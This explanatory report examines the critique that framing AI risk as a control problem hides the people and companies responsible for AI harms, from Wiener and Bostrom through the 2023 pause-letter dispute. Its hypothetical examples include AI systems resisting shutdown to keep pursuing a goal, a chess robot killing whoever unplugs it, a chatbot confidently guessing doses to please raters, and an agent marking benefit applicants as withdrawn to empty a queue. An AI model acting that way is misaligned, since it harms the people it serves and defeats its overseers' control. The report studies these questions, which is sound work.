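# The objection that framing AI risk as a control problem hides the people responsible for AI harms

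## What is the control problem, and what is the objection to it?

The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a highly capable AI system does what its makers intend, and that people can correct it if it does not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far outperform people in practically every field. He asked how the sponsor of a project to build such a machine could ensure that it pursued the sponsor's goals. People now ask much the same question about chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision).

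Some scholars think this is the wrong place to start. Most of them work in AI ethics or in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technologies and social arrangements shape each other. They object that asking how to control the machine treats it as the culprit, so readers lose sight of the companies and governments whose decisions caused the harm. The ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio have made one version of this objection, about talk of "autonomous" machines. Critics of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training made another.

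### Why a system might pursue aims nobody intended

The worry behind the control problem predates the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described programs that learned checkers from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had written the method of learning, but the resulting strategy was new to him. Wiener then imagined a bottle factory with a program that aims to maximize output. The owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has stated his purpose incompletely, and he finds out too late to step in. Wiener's advice for machines too fast to interrupt was to check beforehand that their goal is what people actually want, and not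 just "a colorful imitation of it".

Later writers took the same idea to extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) imagines an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how an AI could keep working indefinitely even if its goal were only to make one million paperclips. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the system and that, after making the paperclips, it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted. Counting again raises the expected value very slightly, while stopping adds nothing. Because the chance of error never reaches zero, the system keeps counting and has a reason to acquire more and more equipment to count with. A system might also resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it that aim, because almost any goal is easier to reach while it is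 still running.

In present systems, the gap between what developers intend and what the system does usually arises in training. Developers find it hard to write down everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, such as the approval of people who rate the system's answers. A system can then learn to win approval in ways the developers didn't intend.

Misalignment is when an AI system acts on aims or tendencies that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The developer is the organisation that builds and trains a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on real tasks or people. One company may be both. Many harms involve a flawed system and an organisation that did not look for the flaw, without any misuse.

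### One harm, described twice

In an invented case, a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. A nurse on the children's ward asks it about an antibiotic that doctors give at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The child weighs 40 pounds, or about 18 kilograms, and the nurse types only "40". The chatbot answers 200 milligrams. The right dose was about 90 milligrams, and the child suffers lasting kidney damage.

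Here is one account of that night. The chatbot assumed the number was in kilograms and did not ask. Human raters had preferred prompt, confident answers during training, so it tended to guess when a number came without a unit. When the nurse typed that the dose looked high, it assured her that the figure was correct.

This is the agency framing, which describes an AI harm by what the system did and why. An engineer can use such a description to search the logs for other numbers without units, test whether the chatbot also guesses about allergies, and change the training. But a reader would not learn from it who put the chatbot on a children's ward, or whether anyone had reason to expect the mistake. The reader may also picture the chatbot as an overconfident junior colleague.

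Another account of the same night describes what people decided and leaves out the chatbot's guess. The developer knew from its own tests that the product seldom asked about missing units, and sold it to hospitals with that result in an appendix. The hospital's purchasing committee approved it after a trial on adult wards, where every chart used kilograms. The chief pharmacist asked for a second trial with children, but the finance director refused because it would have taken six weeks. The ward manager then dropped the rule that a second nurse must check each dose.

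That is the accountability framing, which describes an AI harm in terms of the people or organisations that decided, allowed or neglected what led to it. An investigator now has four decisions to ask about and someone to ask about each. But she does not know why the answer was 200, so she cannot tell whether it will happen again. The hospital could dismiss the finance director and bring back the second check, but the chatbot would still guess on every other ward. Even if the developer stopped the guessing, the same committee would approve the next product in the same way.

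The case also shows how responsibility, accountability and liability differ, though people often use the words interchangeably. Someone is responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them morally for it. The finance director may be partly responsible, depending on what she knew about the risk when she refused the trial. Someone is accountable for an outcome if they are obliged to explain it to others and face consequences for it. The hospital's chief executive may have to answer to the parents and to a regulator even if she had never heard of the chatbot. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without moral fault. In many countries, for example, an employer must pay for harm that its staff cause by carelessness at work, even if it chose and trained them well.

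A company can also pay for a harm without accepting responsibility for it. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation, "without any admission of responsibility".

The child in the hospital story could get the wrong dose even if everyone behaved well. The developer might have tested for missing units and found no problem, the hospital might have run a careful trial on the children's ward, and the nurse might have followed every rule. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no person meets the usual conditions for being blamed, such as having been able to foresee it. Part of the dispute is whether such gaps are common or mostly an excuse.

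### The objection in four claims

The objection contains at least four claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. Critics tend to present them as a single charge.

1. AI systems are not agents. They have no aims or choices of their own, and to write as if they had is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to something that is not human.
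2. Calling AI systems agents lowers the blame that people put on the companies behind them.
3. Companies gain from such talk, or use it on purpose.
4. Such talk draws attention away from the harms that AI systems are causing now.

Even if chatbots are not agents in any sense, people who read "the chatbot gave the wrong dose" might blame the hospital just as much as people who read about the purchasing committee. The wording would then be inaccurate, but it wouldn't hide who was responsible. And if a future system really is an agent, its developer could still exaggerate its independence to escape a lawsuit. The claim about companies combines two claims, that a firm profits from the way newspapers describe its products and that it planned this, and the first can be true without the second. The claim about attention assumes that concern for one kind of harm reduces concern for another, which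 may be true of a newspaper's front page but not of a whole field of research.

Each claim needs different evidence, so the later sections test them separately. Whether a machine can be an agent depends partly on what "agent" means. Experiments can test whether the word shifts blame by having people read different accounts of the same accident and say who is at fault. Judging companies' motives requires looking at what they said after real incidents and in court, and testing the claim about attention requires some measure of where concern and effort have gone.

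The charge that the control problem hides people rests mainly on the claims about blame and attention. Showing that machines have no will would neither establish that charge nor refute the early arguments about unintended aims. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that a superintelligence is better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a mere tool, but it also warns that anthropomorphism is a rich source of mistakes on the subject. Yudkowsky thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". The paperclip argument requires only a system that steers events towards some result, whether or not it has feelings or could sensibly be blamed.

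### Did the early authors leave people out?

Early texts on the control problem contain more about the people who build and pay for AI than one might expect, though most of it is brief. If the objection were right about the problem's origins, these texts should contain little about those people.

Bostrom's own definition begins with people, using the principal–agent problem from economics. This problem arises when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act in its interest. The agent may want something different and may know things the principal does not. A summary of his chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a busy house buyer who hires someone to view houses and cannot tell how many that person visited.

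Bostrom finds two such relations in a project to build superintelligence. The sponsor depends on developers, who might not act in the sponsor's interest, and the project as a whole depends on the system it is building, which might not act in the project's interest. He first uses "control problem" for both relations, but a page later he uses it only for the one between the project and the system. The change in wording is small, but critics object to exactly this kind of narrowing.

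Bostrom says that problems like the one between a project's sponsor and its developers are everywhere in economic and political life, and that people have many ways of handling them, such as background checks on key staff, good version control for software, and independent monitors and auditors. In a table, he writes that "Standard management techniques apply" to this problem, whereas the control problem needs new ones. But he warns that precautions cost money and slow the work, so a project that believes it is in a close race may skimp on them, and the resulting failure could be catastrophic. In an endnote, he traces the problem through a chain from voters to a politician, a government department, a research consortium and finally one technician, Dr. T. R. Eason, who sneaks in at night and changes "serve humanity" in the code to "serve Dr. T. R. Eason".

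Bostrom mentions people again when he discusses tripwires, which are tests that shut a system down when it shows signs of danger. He points out that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on. Still, he gives the sponsor and the developers about a page, and nearly all the rest of the chapter is about the machine.

Retellings tended to drop the qualifications. The IEET summary describes the relation between sponsor and developers as a standard problem that "may pose difficulties, but nothing too unusual", and does not mention races or catastrophe. *Superintelligence 13*, the page of an online reading group that discussed the chapter in 2014, calls it the well-known problem of getting an employee to do what one wants. In the comments there, a political scientist complained of "a shortfall of socio-political realism". The commenter said that too many participants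 wrote "we" and "us" as if all designers would be similarly benign, when real politics includes rival states and security agencies competing for funds. Someone in the community that discussed the control problem had therefore raised part of the objection within months of the book's publication.

Bostrom had given the human danger more prominence in his 2003 essay, which named two ways a superintelligence might fail to benefit humanity. The first was that its creators decide to build it to serve only themselves or some other select group. In that case the machine does exactly what its makers intend, and everyone else has reason to fear the makers. The second was that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goals, as in the paperclip example.

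Norbert Wiener at first thought the danger came entirely from the people who made and owned the machines. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had speculated in *Le Monde* about a machine that would govern states. Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to control everybody else. He also wrote that anyone who throws responsibility for a decision on a machine, whether or not the machine can learn, is casting that responsibility "to the winds". This is close to the modern objection, but Wiener evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns, since in 1960 he also warned that learning machines could escape their makers' control.

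Yudkowsky set people aside because he thought the technical problem came first. Until somebody solves the problem of making a powerful AI pursue any chosen goal, he argued, the designer's wishes "will be irrelevant to the outcome", and arguing about which goal to choose is like planning the victory party before the revolution. Bostrom treated the human problem as one that managers already understood, while Yudkowsky treated part of it as premature. Yudkowsky's argument is strong for a machine that nobody can steer, but much weaker for the hospital chatbot, where a longer trial or a second nurse would have prevented the harm. Even a designer whose wishes cannot affect the outcome can be held responsible for deciding to switch the machine on.

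Yudkowsky later came to dislike the name "control problem". In *AI alignment* (2015), he wrote that it can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. He preferred "alignment" because aiming the rocket is part of building it, and that wording at least draws attention back to the builders.

The early authors did consider the people behind AI, but they mostly left out anyone those people must answer to. Both of Bostrom's problems are problems for the sponsor, who wants loyal developers and a machine that does as it should. He allows that the sponsor might be humanity as a whole, but it might also be one rich individual. In the invented hospital, the developer could have delivered exactly what the hospital ordered and noted in the manual that the chatbot reads every weight as kilograms, and the chatbot could have worked exactly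 as the developer intended. Neither of Bostrom's problems would then have arisen, but the child's parents would still be waiting for an explanation.

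## How can talk of autonomous machines hide people?

The belief that technology runs by itself is much older than AI, and people have long used it as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, told the Nuremberg court that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from finishing its work of destroying humanity. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) thought this failed as an apology, but he was interested in how willingly European and American readers had accepted it from the man who ran the German war economy.

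Winner used "autonomous technology" to name the belief that technology has somehow escaped human control and follows its own course. He found versions of it in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and he called it "patently bizarre", at least on the surface. He wanted to know why intelligent people held it anyway.

Winner answered partly that large organisations really do make it hard to find who did something. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's defence argued that he was an insignificant part of the army's vast machinery, too close to the killing to be at fault. His superiors said they had been too far away to know about it. Winner called this an arrangement "in which everyone is safe except the victims". A driver who injures a pedestrian may have an extenuating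 circumstance, such as having swerved to avoid a speeding car, but in a large technical system everybody who works there has one. Some officials also arrange in advance not to hear what they would rather not know.

Winner also described Kaiser Wilhelm II as a ruler who could start a system but not stop it. On August 1, 1914, the Kaiser ordered a general mobilization, which set off a plan that the German army had been preparing since 1892. Each of the army's forty corps needed about 6,000 railway cars, and the timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. But the historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source for the story, pointed to evidence that the army could have halted.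 If so, Moltke's claim about the plan stopped the Kaiser, and talk of an unstoppable machine hid the choice Moltke was making.

Some of Winner's contemporaries thought that all talk of autonomous technology hides the people in control. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Karl Marx had said much the same of the factory, where the machinery seemed to rule the worker but the owner actually did. Winner granted that such criticism made a great deal of sense, but he didn't accept that the loss of control was only an appearance. He thought the belief that people are in control is sometimes the irrational one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer may set up an evolving program whose limits he does not understand, and so does not deserve full credit for what it achieves. Winner pointed out that, by the same reasoning,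 nobody could hold the programmer fully responsible if the program turned out to be lethal.

Winner resolved this problem by rereading *Frankenstein*. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature is harmless when it first opens its eyes. Victor Frankenstein runs from the room, makes no arrangements for it and does not meet it again for more than two years, by which time it has killed. Winner argued that people release technologies into the world "but not in a context of sufficient care". On this view, a machine's independence does not excuse its maker and may be a sign that the maker abandoned it.

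### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a more exact account of how computers get in the way of blame. She started from the idea that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily, and that an accountable person steps forward to answer for it. She then described four barriers that keep people from stepping forward. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, go back over the four and ask what machine learning has done to them. (In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes largely from data, and not from rules that a programmer wrote out.)

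Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The manufacturer had reused software from earlier models but left out their mechanical safety locks. One fault appeared only when an operator quickly corrected an entry on the screen. The programmer, the engineers who dropped the locks, the managers who approved the design and the operators all contributed to the overdoses, but no single person had made all the decisions that led to them. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, uses the case to explain Nissenbaum's barriers, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

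The second barrier is the idea of "bugs." Programmers describe errors as a natural hazard of any large program. If a bank's software charges a customer twice and the bank calls it a bug, the word suggests that nobody did anything wrong. Sometimes that is true, but better methods make more errors avoidable, so an error that was once nobody's fault can later be negligence.

People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. A loan officer might tell an applicant that "the computer turned you down", and the applicant may not ask who chose the criteria. Nissenbaum thought this excuse plausible because computers now do work that people in responsible positions used to do, so the blame seems to pass to the computer along with the job. She compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet played a part in the death but didn't intend anything.

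The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises from contracts. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an accounting program in a sealed box. The licence inside states that the software company keeps all rights in the program and accepts no responsibility for errors, and that he agreed to these terms by breaking the seal. Even if the company has disclaimed liability, it may still owe its customers an explanation.

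Only two of these barriers are about how people talk. "It was a bug" and "the computer did it" are claims that someone else could contradict. Many hands and one-sided licences would hide people just as well even if everyone described computers accurately.

### What machine learning changes

Machine learning increases the number of people involved in building a system. One group formulates the task and collects the data, another chooses a type of model, a third trains many versions and picks the best by some measure, and a fourth monitors the chosen version in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company has already trained. Many people built that model too, so responsibility is also hard to trace within each component. If a hiring program built this way marks down women, the cause could lie with the company that trained the general model, the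 firm that adapted it, or the employer that used it for a purpose neither had in mind. Cooper and colleagues insist, however, that tracing such a harm is a technical challenge that people can meet.

The change to "bugs" is subtler. In 1996 a company that called an error unavoidable was often dodging blame, but some errors in machine learning really are unavoidable, because the method is statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If a health service runs it on 10,000 patients, about 600 will get a wrong answer. If 590 people complain, the developer can reply that the program is performing slightly better than promised. If 1,200 complain, the developer can say that there must be a bug. Both replies may be accurate, but they leave open who decided that 94% was good enough and what the health service should do for the patients who will predictably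 get wrong answers.

Developers can also blame mathematics. Northpointe sold American courts a program that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and in 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that its errors were biased against Black defendants. The company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which its program showed no bias. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but somebody still had to choose which one the program would satisfy. Developers can also blame chance. Changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour detector performs, so a missed tumour looks like bad luck, even though a person chose to train the detector that way and to release that version.

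Companies also increasingly own systems without being liable for the harm they cause. Vendors refuse independent audits because their models are trade secrets, and manufacturers blame whoever was using the product. Cooper and colleagues mention Tesla, which has blamed drivers for misusing a feature it named "Autopilot". (A later section discusses "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a machine.) For harms that no one can trace to a single fault, the paper recommends strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if no one proves carelessness.

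They also give an example of a barrier that people did weaken. When researchers found that machine-learning programs discriminated, many treated this as something developers ought to fix, rather than blaming bugs or the nature of the method. They designed ways of training programs to behave fairly even on biased data. This counts against the idea that technical language always lets people avoid responsibility, since the same researchers who spoke of models "learning" bias went on to demand more of the people who built them.

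### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The barriers explain how people avoid blame after a harm, while *Reframing AI Discourse* (Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, 2017) examines the picture of AI that readers have beforehand. It argues that "autonomy" has a modest technical meaning for engineers and a much grander one for everyone else, and that fear of uncontrollable AI comes from confusing the two meanings.

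They explain the technical meaning of autonomy using a program that ranks companies by fixed criteria and buys shares in the best. When two companies tie, one version asks the user to choose, while another picks the first in alphabetical order or tosses a digital coin. The version that doesn't ask seems more autonomous. Running without human help isn't enough, though, since a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too. The programmer of the prime-number printer settled every step in advance, whereas what the share-buying program does depends on market data that arrive while it runs. An artefact is autonomous, in this sense, to the extent that it selects its actions while running, based on conditions around it and without human intervention. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer, and a wheeled robot that tours the neighbourhood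 watering dry gardens is more autonomous than either.

Autonomy of this kind makes machines harder to predict because people lack the information the machine is using. The owner of the watering robot doesn't know where it is because she hasn't been watching it and doesn't know which gardens are dry. With the same information and rules, she could in principle work it out. Johnson and Verdicchio add that the machine's equipment and program limit what it can do, so although nobody can say where a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will be in ten minutes, it will not be on the ceiling.

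Human autonomy is the capacity to make decisions, to choose and to act, and philosophers have traditionally tied it to free will and moral responsibility. A newspaper reader who learns that a machine is "autonomous" may therefore imagine that it has interests of its own, and infer that programming cannot control it because it might disobey. She then overlooks the people who wrote its program, since it hardly seems to matter who they were if the machine chooses for itself.

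Johnson and Verdicchio accuse several writers of making this slide. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess-playing robot that would kill somebody who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is off and nothing in its goal counts against murder. He called this a "drive for self-protection". Johnson and Verdicchio say he has forgotten that the phrase is a metaphor. They argue that anything resembling self-protection would have to come from the robot's instructions, and that it couldn't stab anyone unless somebody had given it an arm, sensors to find the victim and software to move the knife. They raise the same objection to Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, who imagined that a machine ordered to make everyone happy might lobotomize people or kill them all.

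In a companion essay, *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio criticise Nick Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligence that plans in secret and then strikes. They compare it to a stock exchange where trading programs carry on after the investors and companies have gone.

### Missing people and a new vocabulary

"Reframing AI Discourse" says these scenarios share a "sociotechnical blindness", meaning blindness to the people and decisions that every AI system depends on. For a chess robot to kill anyone, people would first have to fund the research, choose the hardware, write or train the software, test it, put the robot in a room with people and decide how closely to watch it. A story that begins with the finished robot leaves these people out and makes the outcome look inevitable, even though any of them might have decided otherwise.

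The remedy is to distinguish a "computational artefact" from an "AI system". The artefact is the program and its hardware, including any sensors and moving parts. The AI system is the artefact together with the people who use it and the institutions that give its operation a meaning. (Most writers use "AI system" for the artefact alone, as does the rest of this report.) A military drone shows why the wider term might help. Even if the artefact selects a target and fires, officers decided to launch it, operators could call it back, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Under the wider definition, it makes no sense to say that an AI system acted without human involvement, because people are part of the system.

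Johnson and Verdicchio's argument combines two claims. The first, which is weaker, is that an artefact stays within the bounds of its programming even when it learns, so fear of uncontrollable machines is misplaced. Their example is a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them. They point out that it learned new words but not new kinds of action, such as accessing internet banking. That was true of a program that could only post messages, but an AI agent with a web browser and permission to run commands can visit a bank's website and could do almost anything there that a person at the same keyboard could. Johnson and Verdicchio also allow that an instruction may enter a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". If so, the fact that every action has an instruction behind it doesn't show that any person foresaw the action.

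Omohundro's argument, like Bostrom's paperclip argument, requires only a program with a goal and enough means to act on people. The program doesn't need free will. A later section discusses the separate question of whether such a program would count as an agent.

The second claim is that releasing a machine that can harm people is a human act, for which the people who release it are responsible. This claim holds even though the first fails. If anything, a company that gives a program wide permissions without knowing how it will use them is more responsible for the harm than the maker of a vacuum cleaner would be. Johnson and Verdicchio use the claim to answer the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a child, which he held nobody could have foreseen. Johnson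 and Verdicchio reply that designers who let a robot gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. Their reply is convincing for the dog, because anyone can foresee that a running robot may hit something. It is less convincing for a program with thousands of possible failures, each of which looks obvious only afterwards. In that case, the designers may be at fault for how they searched for failures, or for releasing the program before they had searched enough.

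In the companion essay, Johnson and Verdicchio concede that "Inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that switching machines off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on them. But they want the fear directed at the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing. On this reading, they are asking who has the duty to solve the control problem, not denying that it exists.

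### Agency laundering

So far the people have dropped out of view through confusion, or because an organisation is too large to see into. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a more specific wrong in 2019, which they named agency laundering. Someone launders their agency by handing a task to a machine, a procedure or another person in a way that keeps others from demanding an account when things go badly. Their conditions are roughly these:

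1. A person or organisation appoints something to carry out a task.
2. It carries out the task, or appears to.
3. The ostensible reason for appointing it is to gain some quality, such as neutrality or security.
4. That quality seems to justify the appointment morally.
5. The arrangement obscures the responsibility of whoever made the appointment.

Critics discuss the evaluation of schoolteachers by algorithm. In a hypothetical example, a school district buys software that scores teachers from their pupils' exam results, and dismisses those with the lowest scores. The district says that the scores are objective, whereas head teachers have favourites. When a dismissed teacher asks what she did wrong, the district tells her that the software produced her score and that the vendor keeps the formula secret. She cannot argue with the software, and the people who decided to dismiss teachers based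 on its scores have not had to defend that decision.

An honest mistake about the machine differs from laundering. Suppose the district wrongly believed that the scores made allowance for poor pupils. It may deserve blame for not checking. But if it shows the teacher how it used her score, admits the error and reconsiders her dismissal, it hasn't laundered anything, because it has given her an account of its decision. Laundering also differs from a responsibility gap, because the members of the school board do meet the conditions for blame, and the software keeps people from saying so.

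The district could do all this without anthropomorphizing the software. It might correctly describe the software as a formula with no will or understanding, which would strengthen the excuse, since a formula has no favourites. The district would be relying on the word "objective", which a campaign against calling machines intelligent or autonomous would not challenge.

### Rewriting the sentence

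*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a commentary published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the most practical proposal for changing the wording. It urges lawmakers to stop writing that AI "makes" decisions and to state which developer, contractor or agency does what. Lawmakers could still write that a program "detects", "classifies", "scores" or "ranks", but they would use "decides" only for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects.

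Brookings gives two reasons to avoid describing machines in human-like terms. The first is that such wording leads readers to attribute less agency to companies and institutions, a claim tested by the experiments in a later section. The second is that the wording is too vague to specify what a product does, which is a problem even if no reader is misled. A buyer can check software against a contract that sets the lighting conditions and the tolerable error rate, but not against one that only requires it to "see an apple". To write the more specific contract, an official must first find out what the product does.

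One of Brookings' examples is the sentence "AI verifies identity." Suppose that it stands in the rules of an office that pays unemployment benefits. "Verifies" is the first problem, because it implies success. What the program does is compare two photographs and produce a number. The sentence also leaves out whoever acts on the number, whoever trained the program, and whoever decided how high the number must be. With invented details filled in, the rule might read:

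*The benefits office pays a contractor to run a face-matching program, which a software company trained on driving-licence photographs. The program scores the likeness of two faces from 0 to 100. The director of the office set the threshold at 80, and staff refuse any applicant who scores below it.*

This version is longer but much better, because a woman the office has refused can ask the director why the threshold is 80, and ask the software company how many of its photographs were of people who look like her. The program is still the subject of one verb, but a person or an organisation is the subject of every verb that describes a choice.

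The new wording is less helpful when the program does something that none of these people expected. For example, it might give low scores to applicants who took their photographs outdoors, because it learned to compare backgrounds as well as faces. An investigator can still use Brookings' vocabulary to write that the program "scores pairs with different backgrounds lower", and then ask who should have tested for it.

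An AI agent that works through many steps is harder to describe this way. Suppose the same office uses one to clear its backlog of claims, and the agent finds that it can close a claim by marking the applicant as withdrawn. "The program changed the status of 412 files" and "The office deployed a program that changed the status of 412 files" are both accurate, but an engineer who reads either sentence might only block the agent from editing that field. If training has given the agent a tendency to do whatever closes claims, it may then start rejecting applicants for missing documents or merging two people's files. The engineer could anticipate this from "The agent was trying to empty the queue," which covers what the agent might do next as well as what it did.

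Once the engineer knows that the agent was working to empty the queue, she can also ask who chose the number of closed claims as the measure of success, a person left out of the careful sentences. That may have been a manager who never touched the software and whose name appears nowhere in the contract.

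## Do warnings of runaway AI serve the companies that build it?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from warnings about machines that nobody can control, much as the school district benefited from deflecting blame onto its software. They think this is true even when the people giving the warnings want the companies to stop. This political form of the objection became prominent in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

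### The pause letter and the reply

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

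Much of the letter is about regulating companies. The signatories wanted new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and "liability for AI-caused harm". They also wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Although the phrase about liability describes the harm as caused by AI, only a person or an organisation could have to pay for it.

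The first source in the letter's footnotes was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, were dismayed by the citation and replied on March 31. Their reply appeared on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with the claim that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

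PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces Gebru and her colleagues' list of present dangers: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They described the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" rather than something inevitable. In another passage, relayed the same day by the post *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they argued that language which exaggerates these systems' abilities and anthropomorphizes them makes people trust ChatGPT uncritically and "misattributes agency". They concluded that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

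Gebru and her colleagues supported some of the letter's proposals, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected mostly to the letter's portrayal of AI as a technology that is on its way and that people must adapt to. They wanted readers to see that the companies building it could choose to build something else.

The letter's critics also suspected its backers' motives. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that the letter advanced a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk's foundation was a major donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so some people thought he wanted to slow down a rival. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, denied that the letter was meant to hinder OpenAI. The suspicion that it was meant to hold back the leading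 company is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that it served the industry, and critics have not always distinguished the two.

Suspicion of the industry grew in May 2023, when company heads issued their own warning. Goudarzi (2023) reported on a one-sentence statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with more than 350 researchers, executives and others. Altman and Hassabis kept building AI, although anyone who believed the statement might have expected them to stop.

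Critics have offered three explanations of what warnings of runaway AI do for a company that builds it. The warnings may advertise the company's product, win it deference and weak rules, or distract people from the harm it is already causing.

### Doom as advertising

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued for the first explanation at greatest length. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview about their book, Bender said that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype". A company that tells people its system might kill everyone is also telling them that the system is very powerful. On this view, "boosters" and "doomers" agree that immensely powerful AI is inevitable and close, and disagree only about whether it will solve every problem or end humanity.

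Companies do sell the idea of immense power. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes their pitch to investors as centered on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of the mental work people do. It cites a newspaper report on Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Within about a year, investors valued the company at $30 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Its name implies a machine so powerful that safety is the main selling point, which is close to what Bender describes.

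A company can claim that its product will be powerful without warning that it is dangerous. In early 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". An investor who reads that learns that the product will be powerful, but gets no reason to expect a government to shut the company down. Adding a warning that the product might kill people makes the investment riskier. To show that the warning helps sales, the critics discussed here would have to compare how investors or customers respond to claims of power with and without it, and they have not done so.

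A comparison with other industries raises the same difficulty. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new trick in drawing attention to a far greater harm that hasn't happened yet. Even the nuclear industry never tried this, and always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril takes the contrast as a sign of how cunning the AI companies are. It might equally show that fear is bad for business, since a frightened public can force power stations to close.

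Many people who believe in the risk of runaway AI also campaign against the companies building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the pause letter with an article arguing that a pause was not enough and that everyone should "Shut it All Down". A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

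Hanna answered this kind of point in the KQED interview by saying that doomers and boosters are often the same people. She cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity dies in one of two endings, and said its lead author works at OpenAI. But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in 2024, a year before the scenario came out, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Hanna is right that the two groups overlap and that many people who work on alignment are employed by the companies they worry about. Kokotajlo's career suggests that believing AI is dangerous can also lead employees to oppose those companies.

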